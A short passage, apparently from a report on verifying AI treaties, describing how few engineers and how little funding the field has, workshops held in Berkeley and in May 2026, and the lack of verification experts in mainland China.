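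There are also very few people to do the work. Cankaya reports that about 40 people attended a workshop in Berkeley to agree on what to build first, and that the field was short of engineers and money. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a larger meeting in May 2026, where more than 100 researchers discussed ways for outsiders to check AI systems, including recomputation and sensors. Funding may improve. Amodo Design reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

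Money would not solve every staffing problem. Cankaya describes the community working on treaty verification in mainland China as "essentially nonexistent". Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a device that only Western engineers had tried to break, and none of these schedules includes time to train Chinese experts to attack it.
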